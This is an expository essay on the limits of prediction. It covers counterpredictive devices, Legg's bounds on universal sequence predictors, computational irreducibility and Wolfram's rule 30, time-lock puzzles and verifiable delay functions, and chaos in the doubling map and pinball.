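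Scriven could reply that the avoider has no deadline and may calculate for as long as he needs. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then have unlimited time as well. Unless the Compatibility Premise is true, neither would ever finish, and they deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle. The halting proof avoids this problem. D has no deadline because the question is only whether it ever stops, and H by assumption always gives an answer after a finite time. Scriven wanted to show that there is an avoider whom no predictor can predict, but his argument shows only that for every predictor there is an avoider she cannot predict, which Lewis and Richardson accept.

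### Secret and revealed predictions

A machine that receives a prediction of its own behaviour can respond by doing something else. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box flashes red if someone enters the prediction "green", and green if someone enters "red". An electronics student could build it, but nobody could enter a correct prediction, even with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the box.

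Rummens and Cuypers express this with equations in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2010). Let P be the prediction and A the later action, each either 0 or 1. The predictor succeeds if P = A. But the machine reads P and does the opposite, so A = 1 − P. Success would therefore require P = 1 − P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. The predictor fails even if she understands the situation perfectly. If she knows she will print 0 by default, she also knows the machine will then output 1, but printing 1 instead would make it output 0.

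Rummens and Cuypers criticise Lewis and Richardson for treating the paradox as a matter of speed. The criticism is right when the prediction is revealed, because inverting one digit takes a single step however long the prediction took. But Lewis and Richardson were discussing an avoider who has to work out the prediction himself, and speed does decide the outcome then. Rummens and Cuypers reply, correctly, that one can always choose an avoider fast enough to defeat a given finite predictor, but Lewis and Richardson had already granted this.

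The box is easy to predict if the prediction is kept from it. A bystander who sees someone enter "green" knows that the red light will flash. The person entering it can know this too, and can write "red" on a slip of paper and keep it in her pocket. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, makes the same point about a predictor that is part of the world, which can store the correct prediction in its memory but cannot reveal it without making it false. Whether the box is predictable therefore depends on whether the task is to write the prediction on a hidden note or to enter it on the keypad. The keypad task has no correct answer, because the machine takes whatever the predictor enters as an input and makes it false.

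Most machines that react to predictions can still be predicted correctly. A machine that must output 0 or 1 can react in only four ways. It can do what the prediction says, do the opposite, always output 0, or always output 1. Only doing the opposite rules out a correct prediction. Rummens and Cuypers describe a machine that always does what is predicted, but they regard it as exceptional and expect that there will generally be no correct prediction when a system reacts to predictions. That seems too pessimistic, especially for quantities that can vary smoothly. Suppose a newspaper forecasts that P per cent of voters will turn out, and the forecast discourages some of them, so that actual turnout is 80 − P/2 per cent. A forecast of 60 per cent leads to a turnout of 50 per cent, but a forecast of 53⅓ per cent is correct, so a pollster who knew how voters react could publish it.

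Philosophers have also asked how the box can exist in a world where Laplace's demon could predict everything. Rummens and Cuypers answer that the demon stands outside the world, so the box cannot react to its prediction. Ismael also argues that nobody inside the world could have the demon's data. To deduce the future from the laws of physics, an observer must know about everything that could interfere, and so must know that their list of present facts is complete. An observer can collect facts forever without learning that the list is complete.

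Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think this second explanation is unnecessary. They compare the paradox to someone who says both that she correctly predicts you will have eggs for breakfast and that hearing her prediction will make you choose not to. Her statement contradicts itself, whatever she knows and whether or not the world is deterministic. Small measurement errors don't explain the failure either. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, notes that one could design a box whose light stays the same as long as a lever is within a certain range, so the predictor would not need the lever's exact position. Dorst still thinks it is worth asking why the world contains no demon that could encounter such a box.

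Garrett and Joaquin's view seems sufficient for computers. An engineer who can read every bit of a small machine's memory and keep outside influences away from it still cannot enter a correct prediction, so missing information cannot be the reason she fails.

### Sequences built to defeat a predictor

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that a predictor that learns from its mistakes can be defeated in the same way as one that must answer only once. As in Macleod and colleagues' definition, the predictor guesses each digit of an endless sequence from the digits before it, but here it must be a program. It has unlimited time and memory, and it counts as having learned the sequence if all its guesses are right after some point.

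For any such program p, another program can generate a sequence that p never learns to predict. The generator runs p to get its first guess and outputs the other digit. It then runs p on that digit and outputs the opposite of the second guess, and so on forever. Suppose p always guesses the digit that has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence begins with 1. Its next guess is 1, so the sequence continues with 0. The digits are now tied and the cycle repeats, giving 101010... The sequence simply alternates, yet p guesses every digit wrong.

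If a predictor makes random guesses, the generator can estimate which digit the predictor is less likely to guess and output that one. In the long run, the predictor is then right hardly more often than someone tossing a coin.

Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The generator consists of p and a few extra instructions for running p and inverting its guesses, so the sequence is more complex than the predictor by at most a constant c that is the same for all predictors. The generator also takes hardly any longer to produce each digit than p takes to guess it, so limiting the computing time of both predictors and generators does not remove the problem.

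Suppose a predictor p learns every sequence with a complexity of n bits or less. The sequence built to defeat p must then have a complexity of more than n bits. That sequence is at most c bits more complex than p, so p must have a complexity of more than n − c bits. A short program therefore cannot learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity, but it can learn some very complex ones. For example, a program that always guesses 0 is right from some point on about any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, however complex its beginning.

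Legg also shows that a predictor needs to be only slightly longer than n bits. It can run all programs of up to n bits in parallel and follow those whose output matches the digits so far. To determine when it has run them for long enough, it needs the number of programs of up to n bits that never stop producing digits, which takes about 1,021 bits to store for n = 1,000. No algorithm can calculate this number for every n, so the proof shows that the predictor exists without giving a general way to find it.

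This result also limits what mathematicians can prove. If they could prove, for some very large n, that a particular program learns every sequence of up to n bits, a short program could find that predictor by checking all possible proofs. The predictor would then have a short description, but Legg has shown that it must have a long one. So in any consistent formal system there is a level of complexity beyond which no such proof exists, even though such predictors exist. Legg estimates that level at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system.

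*Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universal if it converges to correct predictions on all computable patterns. The method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s achieves this and has a short description, but no algorithm can carry it out. Legg concludes that no computable method is both this general and this simple. He adds that the same limit applies to computer programs that learn to choose actions for reward, since they have to predict which actions will bring it.

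The sequences that require complex predictors are also extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one fixed, fairly short predictor learns every sequence whose nth digit appears within 2^n steps for all but finitely many n. This predictor does far more computation than the program that generates the sequence. To guess a digit after seeing 100, it may run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, a total of more than 10^60 steps. A simple predictor therefore exists for any sequence that people are likely to meet, but it would take far too long to be useful.

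### Predicting a system from the inside

Whether part of a system can simulate the whole depends on what the simulation has to achieve. Some people draw the more general conclusion that no part can, because it would have to simulate itself simulating the system, and so on without end.

One version of the claim is that no part of a computer's memory can store an exact description of the whole memory whichever state the whole is in. Suppose a computer has 1,000 bits of memory and a predictor inside it uses 600 of them. The whole memory can be in 2^1,000 different states but the predictor's part in only 2^600, so the predictor cannot have a separate record for each state of the whole. It may still be able to describe the actual state. If the other 400 bits are all 0, for example, recording that fact takes very little space. A program can even contain a complete description of its own text, as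 some programs that print their own source code do.

Another version concerns speed. A computer that had to calculate every event in the world, including its own calculations, would fall behind. Svozil recounts that Karl Popper, in 1950, compared this problem to that of Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes much longer to write about each period of his life than he took to live it. Svozil also quotes David Wolpert's conclusion that the universe cannot contain a computer that processes information as fast as the universe does.

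Popper tried to use such difficulties to prove that no predictor can fully foresee its own future. In one of his arguments, a computer must predict whether it will later be able to answer a mathematical question that is undecidable for it. Rummens and Cuypers object that an engineer could build a computer that responds to every mathematical question with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

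These limits apply to a predictor that must reproduce everything exactly, and few predictors need to. An astronomer who calculates where Jupiter will be next year is part of the solar system, but, as Rummens and Cuypers remark, she can safely ignore the gravitational effect of her own calculations. Sometimes a predictor's own activity is too large to ignore but simple enough to include. Suppose a program must forecast when its computer's disk will be full. The disk has 100 gigabytes free, other programs write 9 gigabytes a day, and the forecasting program writes 1 gigabyte of records a day. It can divide 100 by the total of 10 gigabytes a day and correctly forecast that the disk will be full in ten days, without simulating itself or anything else.

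## Computational irreducibility: when there is no shortcut

Forecasting the full disk took one division, as did finding the position of Turing's wheel after a million clicks. For many other processes, nobody knows a method much quicker than running them. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who began studying very simple programs in the early 1980s, holds that most processes with complicated behaviour are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can compute their later states substantially faster than by running them.

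Wolfram writes in Wolfram Science's *History of computational irreducibility* that he had stated the idea explicitly by 1984. Scientists had long known of equations they could not solve. Newton wrote in 1684 that exact and easily calculated laws for the motions of many planets were probably beyond any human mind. But according to Wolfram, most scientists assumed that somebody clever enough would eventually find a formula.

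### Rule 90 and rule 30

Wolfram's standard examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is an endless row of cells that are either 0 (white) or 1 (black). At each step, every cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Each rule is named after the number its eight outputs form when read in binary.

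| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from a single black cell, rules 90 and 30 produce these rows:

| Row | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
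| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. After two steps, a cell depends in the same way on the cells two places to its left and right, because the influences from nearer cells cancel out. After four steps it depends on the cells four places away, and so on for every power of two. A program can therefore advance the row by 1,000 steps in jumps of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8, which takes six passes over the row instead of a thousand. This works for any starting row. If the starting row contains a single 1, the row after n steps matches row n of Pascal's triangle, with 1 for each odd number, 0 for each even number, and an extra 0 between adjacent entries. Row 4 of the triangle is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, which gives 100000001.

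Row n can have up to 2n + 1 cells, so running a rule for n rows takes about n² cell updates, or about a million for a thousand rows. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) state in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that row n under rule 90 can be calculated directly in only O(n) steps.

Under rule 30, a cell takes the value of its left neighbour, inverted if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. Nobody has found a way to compute a later row of the whole pattern without computing the rows before it, but parts of the pattern are regular. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (Rowland, 2006) shows that at every row whose number is a power of two, a region of the starting row reappears on the right side, and the pattern begins again there.

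A pattern's appearance doesn't reliably show whether it has a shortcut. Wolfram sorts the 256 rules into four classes by the patterns they produce. According to Tabatabaei Ghomi, Wolfram claims that there are no shortcuts in class three (random patterns) or class four (a mixture of order and randomness). But rule 90, Tabatabaei Ghomi's example of class three, has a shortcut.

Wolfram's general argument comes from his principle of computational equivalence. As Tabatabaei Ghomi presents it, the principle includes the conjecture that any process that doesn't settle into a constant or repeating pattern is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation given the right starting state. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is universal, but mathematicians have proved universality for only a few automata. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* lists the universality of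 rule 30 as an unsolved problem. Even a universal automaton can be easy to predict from some starting rows. Under rule 110, for example, an all-white row stays white forever.

### The rule 30 prizes

Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered prizes for answering three questions about the centre column, the successive values of the original black cell. The column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in rule 30 contest* lists the questions, each worth $10,000: whether the column ever becomes periodic, whether 0 and 1 occur equally often on average, and whether computing the nth cell takes at least O(n) effort.

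Wolfram reports that the column does not become periodic in its first billion steps. In the preprint *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (September 2026), Condrey proves that no column ever becomes constant if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells. If those cells all lie within w places of the centre, the centre cell can keep its starting value for at most the first w + 2 rows. Constant columns are the simplest periodic columns. Condrey makes no claim about columns that end up repeating a longer pattern, and describes the first prize problem as still open.

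On the second question, *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) argues that 0 and 1 are equally likely in every later cell if a fair coin decides each cell of the starting row. The proof relies on a lemma that the XOR of a fair bit and any other bit is fair, even if the second bit depends on the first. The lemma is false, because the XOR of a bit with itself is always 0, but the theorem is true and can be proved another way. To produce a given block of k cells under rule 30, one can freely choose the two rightmost of the k + 2 cells above it, and the rule then fixes the others from right to left. Every block therefore has exactly four possible predecessors, so if all starting blocks of a given length are equally likely, all later ones are too. This does not answer the prize question, which concerns one particular starting row.

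The lower bound in the third question is modest, since running the rule takes about n² updates. One way to get far below O(n) would be a finite-state machine that reads the binary digits of n and outputs the nth cell, which would take only 20 steps for the millionth cell. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026), also from September, shows that any such machine reading the last digit first must have at least 8,191 states. A larger machine might still exist, and the paper does not claim to answer any of the three questions.

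### The search for a definition

Zwirn and Delahaye wanted an exact definition of irreducibility. Wolfram's informal version, that one has to go through all the earlier states, is too strict if taken literally. A program might compute a slightly altered version of each of the automaton's rows and correct only the last one. It would not be a shortcut, even though it never computes the exact earlier rows.

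A definition of irreducibility also has to cover a whole family of outputs. Zwirn and Delahaye observe that the fastest program for any finite piece of data d, such as the billionth centre cell of rule 30, is something like "print d". Irreducibility can therefore only mean that no single program computes the nth state quickly for every n. Gorard (2018) overlooks this in *The Slowdown Theorem*. He calls a computation reducible if another machine of the same type gets the answer for one fixed input in fewer steps, which makes every long computation with a short answer reducible.

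Zwirn and Delahaye first considered a test of irreducibility based on Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program measure that Legg applied to sequences, but the test does not exclude predictable automata. It counts an automaton as irreducible if describing its nth row always takes more bits than describing n, so that each row preserves the number of steps that produced it. A rule that adds a black cell at each end of a black block also preserves the number of steps, yet anyone can write down its nth row directly. The test is also useless for a process that outputs only 0 or 1, because its outputs cannot become more and more complex.

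Another possible way to define irreducibility uses logical depth, a measure proposed by Charles Bennett. The depth of a string is roughly the time its shortest program takes to produce it. A million 0s have little depth for their length, since a short loop can print them. A random string also has little depth, because its shortest program just contains the string and prints it. A deep string has a short program that takes a long time to produce it. One could call an automaton irreducible if the depth of its nth row is of order n² for infinitely many n. This definition fails for processes that output only 0 or 1, because those outputs are never deep. Depth also allows a different shortest program for each row, while the question is whether one program can handle them all.

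A definition based only on speed avoids both problems. Under this definition, an automaton is irreducible if no program that computes every row can reach the nth row in fewer than about n² steps. Zwirn and Delahaye rejected it because it leaves out the idea of following the same path. A program might take as long as the automaton but reach the nth row by a completely different route.

Their final definition compares every program with the fastest one that lists all the rows in order. Let T(n) be the time this lister takes to reach row n, so its average time per row is T(n)/n. A program counts as an approximation of the lister if it meets two conditions:

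1. On its way to row n, it writes down data r_1, r_2, r_3 and so on, in order.
2. One fixed conversion program turns each r_i into row i, in a time that becomes negligible compared with T(i)/i as i grows.

An automaton is irreducible if every program that computes all its rows is an approximation in this sense.

No program can then be faster than the fastest lister by more than a constant factor. The proof starts with any program that computes every row and inserts the conversion after each r_i, which produces a program that lists all the rows. The n conversions together take a negligible share of T(n), so the new program is hardly slower than the original. But the new program is a lister, so it can't be substantially faster than the fastest lister, and therefore neither can the original.

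Read literally, the time limit on the conversion is too tight for whole rows. A program could run rule 30 with the colours swapped and swap them back only in the last row, which is no shortcut. But if the lister takes about n² steps, it averages n steps per row, and swapping the colours of 2n + 1 cells takes longer than that. The program is therefore not an approximation, so rule 30 would not count as irreducible. This problem does not arise if only the centre cell of each row is required, because swapping its colour takes a single step.

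Zwirn and Delahaye had no proof that any particular process satisfies their definition. Their table of running times lists rule 90 twice, once among the rules with a direct method and again beside rule 110 among those without a known one. The second entry seems to be a mistake for rule 30, which their text discusses together with rule 110. Rules 30 and 110 are both on their list of candidates, along with the nth prime number and 2^n written in decimal. But 2^n doesn't belong there, because it can be computed without listing all the powers before it. Listing them all means writing a number of digits that grows as n², while repeated squaring (2, 2², 2⁴, 2⁸) skips most of them and, with fast multiplication, takes time nearly proportional to n.

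### What the time hierarchy theorem proves

There is a proof that some families of questions have no large shortcut. Let DTIME(f(n)) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some machine can solve within a constant multiple of f(n) steps, where n is the length of the input. For Turing machines with two tapes, the time hierarchy theorem is

$$\mathrm{DTIME}(f(n))\subsetneq\mathrm{DTIME}(f(n)\,g(n))$$

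whenever f(n) is greater than n and easy enough to compute, and g(n) grows faster than log n. The symbol ⊊ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right, which contains more besides. For example, there are problems that a machine can solve in about n² log² n steps but no machine can solve in about n².

The proof uses the same method as the avoider that copies the predictor. A machine runs each program on the program's own text for a limited time and gives the opposite answer, so any program that finishes within the limit gives a different answer from the machine on at least one input. The factor g(n) allows for the extra time needed to simulate one machine on another.

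Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that no one can significantly speed up a universal machine on all its inputs, because that would speed up every program it runs. This suggests a limit for rule 110 too, provided that translating programs into rows of cells takes little time. But the limit applies to all starting rows together, so somebody may still find a shortcut for a row with a single black cell. The theorem gives no limit for rule 30, because nobody has shown that rule 30 is universal.

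A definition of computational irreducibility also has to ignore constant factors, because otherwise no process would be irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye cite the linear speed-up theorem, under which any Turing machine has an equivalent that runs in any chosen fraction of its time, plus the time needed to read the input. The equivalent machine is faster because it handles several symbols at once.

### Short runs and rough answers

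Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility rules out much less prediction than Wolfram suggests. One of his arguments uses a colony that starts with one bacterium and doubles every generation, with no deaths. Algorithm A goes through the colony in every generation and adds 1 for each bacterium present. Algorithm B doubles the total once per generation. Algorithm C calculates 2^n directly, which takes only about log n multiplications with repeated squaring.

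Without algorithm C, there would be no direct formula, and one would have to go through the generations one by one. But B would still reach the answer long before A, so the lack of a formula is not enough to make a process unpredictable, as Rudy Rucker's reading of Wolfram seems to imply.

Tabatabaei Ghomi also describes B′, a wasteful version of B. It performs more operations than B, but its running time, like B's, grows in proportion to n. If it needed 100 operations per generation, the counts would be as follows:

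| Generations | A (additions) | B (doublings) | B′ (operations) | C (multiplications) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 5 | 500 | 3 |
| 9 | 511 | 9 | 900 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 2,000 | 5 |

A has by far the worst growth rate of the four, yet it can predict B′ for the first nine generations. B can always predict B′, although their growth rates are the same. A theorem about growth rates applies only when n is large enough, so it may not matter to somebody who wants to know about the ninth generation.

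Hard problems can also have easy approximate answers. Some writers call a process irreducible if predicting it is NP-hard, which roughly means that nobody knows a method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the input's size. The standard example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10^62 centuries for 100 towns. That must be the time needed to check every route, since good exact methods solve most problems of this size quickly on an ordinary computer. But his main point doesn't depend on the estimate, because even for much larger problems, a fast method can find a route only slightly longer than the shortest.

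His third objection is that an irreducible process may become predictable when described in less detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on elementary cellular automata by coarse-graining, which here means replacing each block of neighbouring cells with a single cell. They looked for a new rule that the larger cells would follow. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) explains that, for such a rule, coarse-graining the starting row and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running the original rule and then coarse-graining.

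Rule 90 is a simple case. Suppose one divides the row into pairs and keeps only the left cell of each pair. After two steps of rule 90, each left cell depends only on the cells two places away, which are the left cells of the neighbouring pairs. The remaining cells therefore follow rule 90 themselves, with one step for every two steps of the original, and one can compute them without error while ignoring the other half of the row.

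Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for automata in all four of Wolfram's classes. These include rule 110, which is universal and which they regard as irreducible. They conclude that complex physical systems can be predictable at some level of description, because scientists usually want only coarse information. They also note that the coarse system may or may not be reducible. In the example above, coarse-graining rule 90 produced rule 90 again.

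The usefulness of a coarse prediction depends on what it leaves out. In Tabatabaei Ghomi's example, coarse-graining may turn rule 110 into rule 0, which makes every cell white. This result shows only that any blocks marked black in the coarse description disappear after one coarse step and never return. The prediction is exact, but it doesn't help someone who is running a program on rule 110 and wants to know its output.

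### What defenders can reply

Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, reply that coarse-graining reveals little about rule 30, where it may allow predictions only a few steps ahead. They also object that nobody can know whether a coarse prediction will keep working for every starting row and any number of steps. The second objection seems mistaken when the coarse-graining is exact. With blocks of two cells, the state of a block after two steps depends on only six cells. If we check all 64 combinations of those cells and the coarse rule is right for each, it will work for every starting row and any number of steps.

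They also tried to find out how often shortcuts exist. They ran every Turing machine of one simple type with three states and two symbols, almost three million in all, on 21 inputs for up to 1,000 steps each. Some machines had not finished by then, so they selected 1,684 cases and used a formula-finding program to fill in the missing values. After a second attempt with longer runs and an improved method, eight cases (0.47%) were left. One of these machines needed 894,481,409 steps to finish.

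Shortcuts were therefore easy to find for most small machines. That would be surprising if irreducibility were the norm, though machines this small may be too simple to be a fair test. The eight machines on which the program failed may still have shortcuts, since Zenil and colleagues attribute the failures to outputs that grew too fast for the program to find a pattern. A formula that fits the known values can also be wrong. In a later test on machines with four states, the program predicted a running time of 45,925 steps for a computation that took 43,739.

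Some philosophers have used irreducibility to define emergence, the appearance of large-scale behaviour that seems unpredictable from a system's parts. Mark Bedau calls such behaviour emergent if it can be derived only by simulation. For example, a formula gives the position of an ideal pendulum at any time, but one has to follow every bounce of a pinball to know where it will be. Bedau later specified that only a complete and accurate derivation requires simulation. Tabatabaei Ghomi answers that no scientific prediction meets that standard, so everything in nature would be emergent. Philippe Huneman adds the condition that emergent behaviour must be regular at a coarser level. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that this does not help, because irreducibility still rules out only perfect prediction of the details.

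This answer is convincing for pinball machines but much less so for computers. An exact copy of a computer gets every digit right, and users often need every digit. For example, a decryption key with one wrong digit is useless. People can also choose how long a program runs, so they can make n large enough for the growth rate to matter. The lack of a shortcut is therefore an obstacle when a task requires the exact result of a long computation.

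### Time-lock puzzles and verifiable delay functions

Cryptographers rely on this obstacle when they want to delay access to information. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed time-lock puzzles, which keep a message secret until somebody has carried out a set number of computing steps. Their method is repeated squaring. Start with 2, square it, divide by 1,081 and keep the remainder, then do the same with the result. Ten squarings give

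4, 16, 256, 676, 794, 213, 1,048, 8, 64, 853.

Suppose the key to a message is the number 100. The setter adds 853 and publishes the sum, 953, together with 1,081 and the instruction to square ten times. Anyone who does the squarings gets 853, and can subtract it from 953 to find the key and read the message.

The setter has a faster way because she made 1,081 by multiplying two primes, 23 and 47. Ten squarings turn 2 into 2^1,024. Euler's theorem lets her subtract any multiple of (23 − 1) × (47 − 1) = 1,012 from the exponent without changing the remainder. That leaves 2^12 = 4,096, whose remainder is 853. With a billion squarings instead of ten, she would need only a few dozen multiplications to reduce the exponent.

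People who do not know the primes have to start each squaring with the result of the one before, so a million computers cannot divide the squarings between them, although several processors working together may speed up each one a little. The puzzle is secure only if there is no other way to save time, which nobody has proved, and if nobody can find the primes. Finding them is easy for 1,081, so real puzzles use numbers with hundreds of digits.

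In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle that was assumed to require about 80 trillion squarings, done one after another. He expected this to take 35 years, but the assumption doesn't limit how fast each squaring can be done. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved the puzzle in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing.

An outsider told that the answer is 853 would normally have to repeat all the squarings to check it. In 2018 Dan Boneh, Joseph Bonneau, Benedikt Bünz and Ben Fisch defined verifiable delay functions, which take a set number of consecutive steps to compute but have an output that anyone can check quickly. A public lottery could use one to turn numbers submitted by players into the winning number. If the computation takes an hour and entries close after ten minutes, the last player cannot work out in time which entry would make her win. Here the primes must be unknown to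 everyone, because anyone who knew them could find the result early.

Benjamin Wesolowski devised one way to check such an output. After someone announces 853, the checker picks a random prime, say 7. Dividing 1,024 by 7 gives 146 with a remainder of 2, so the person who did the squarings sends the remainder of 2^146, which is 491. The checker raises 491 to the 7th power, multiplies by 2², divides by 1,081 and confirms that the remainder is 853. The prime must be unpredictable, because a cheat who knew it in advance could pick any number in place of 491 and calculate a false result to match. Real systems choose from an enormous range of primes, and the check takes hardly any longer for ten billion squarings than for ten.

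## Chaos: when small errors grow

Everyone who attempts a time-lock puzzle starts from the same exact number, so only the amount of work delays the answer. A weather forecaster must start from measurements, which are never exact. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from the middle of an earlier run, typing in values from a printout that showed three decimal places, while the computer's memory held six. The second run stayed close to the first for a while, then drifted away until the two no longer resembled each other.

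Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, gives a standard definition. A system has this property if there is some distance ε such that, arbitrarily close to every starting state, there is another whose path is at least ε away from the first at some later time. Chaos usually means deterministic behaviour in which such small differences grow exponentially, for example by doubling at every step.

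### The doubling map

One of the simplest chaotic systems is the doubling map. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it, and subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more:

$$x_{n+1}=2x_n \bmod 1$$

Two starting values that differ by a thousandth soon lead to very different results. The distances in the table treat 1 and 0 as the same point, because the map restarts from 0 whenever x reaches 1.

| Step | Start at 0.300 | Start at 0.301 | Distance |
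|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.204 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.816 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.264 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 0.400 | 0.528 | 0.128 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.056 | 0.256 |

The reason is easiest to see in binary. Doubling a number moves every digit one place left, and subtracting 1 removes the digit that has crossed the point. For example, 0.1011 becomes 0.011, then 0.11, then 0.1. Each step therefore uses up one bit of the starting value.

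Suppose an observer has measured the starting value to ten binary digits. She can say whether x is in the lower or upper half of its range at the start and after each of the first nine steps, because each answer is one of her ten digits. After the tenth step, x could be anywhere in its range, and she can only guess which half it is in. To forecast twenty steps instead of ten, she would need a measurement about a thousand times as precise.

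The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast small errors grow on average. For a rule T that acts on a single number, it is

$$\lambda=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\ln\left|T'(x_i)\right|$$

Here T′(x_i) is the slope of the rule at x_i, which is the factor by which that step multiplies a very small error. The logarithm turns the repeated multiplication into a sum, so that one can take an average. The doubling map has a slope of 2 everywhere, which gives an exponent of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the exponent is positive and errors grow at the average rate, an error of size δ reaches the largest tolerable size Δ after about

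$$n\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

steps. An error of 0.001 in the doubling map therefore reaches 0.5 after about nine steps. If the exponent is negative, errors shrink on average, and a rough measurement is enough for a long forecast.

Werndl warns that a positive exponent is an average over an infinitely long run, so errors may grow slowly or even shrink for any finite time. For example, the logistic map, which replaces x with 4x(1 − x), also has an exponent of ln 2, but its slope varies with x. Starting values of 0.50 and 0.51 lead to 1 and 0.9996, so the distance between them falls from 0.01 to 0.0004 in one step. The next step gives 0 and 0.0016, and the distance begins to grow again. According to Werndl, Lorenz's 1963 equations also have regions where errors shrink for a while. A forecaster may therefore be able to predict further ahead from some starting states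 than from others.

### Chaos without irreducibility

The doubling map also has a direct formula. After n steps, x is 2^n times the starting value, minus the whole-number part. If the starting value is exactly 1/11, x returns to 1/11 every ten steps, so it will be 1/11 after a million steps, and nobody has to calculate the steps in between. The process is therefore not computationally irreducible. But even with a faster computer, someone who knows the starting value only to four decimal places, as 0.0909, loses track of x after about 13 steps.

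When rule 30 starts from a single black cell, we know the starting row exactly, so there is no measurement error to grow, yet nobody has found a shortcut to the millionth row. Forecasting rule 30 therefore takes more computing or a new mathematical idea, rather than the better measurement that would extend a forecast of the doubling map.

### Pinball and the limits of skill

Heninger (2023), in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, calculates how quickly the path of a pinball becomes unpredictable. He considers a simplified game in which a ball moves without friction among three round disks of radius R, each at least a distance L from the others. Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance db when it reaches a disk. It then hits the curved edge at a slightly different angle, with an error of at least db/R. The rebound doubles this error, so by the time the ball has travelled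 the distance L to the next disk, its path is off by at least 2L/R times the original distance. After N collisions, this gives

$$db_N\geq\left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^N db_0$$

With disks of radius 2 cm placed 5 cm apart, the error grows at least fivefold at each collision. An initial error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 cm after 12 collisions. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball may miss a disk that it was forecast to hit in the centre.

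Heninger overstates the limit when he says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than this. Under the principle, greater precision about position means less precision about momentum, but for something as heavy as a pinball both can be far more precise than his figure implies. Correcting this hardly changes the result, because a millionfold improvement in precision would add only eight or nine collisions to the forecast.

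Heninger concludes that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence, however advanced, because a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. He acknowledges that professional players do much better than beginners. They catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, which mostly keeps it out of the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic.

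On the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *You can't predict a game of pinball*, readers mostly accepted the calculation but disputed the conclusion. One commenter objected that Heninger's simplified game has no player, so it cannot show how well anyone could play. The commenter argued that someone who can act often needs only short forecasts, and gave the example of fusion reactors, whose hot gas is extremely chaotic but stays in place because fast control systems keep correcting it. A later reviewer quoted the writer Gwern's remark that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by tiredness.

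The doubling map shows why control can be much easier than prediction. Suppose a controller has to keep x alternating between 1/3 and 2/3, and can measure x to within 0.001 and shift it slightly after each step. Each correction leaves x within 0.001 of the right value, the next step doubles the error to at most 0.002, and the next correction reduces it again. The controller can continue like this forever. An observer who measures an uncontrolled x once with the same device and predicts its path from there loses track after about nine steps.

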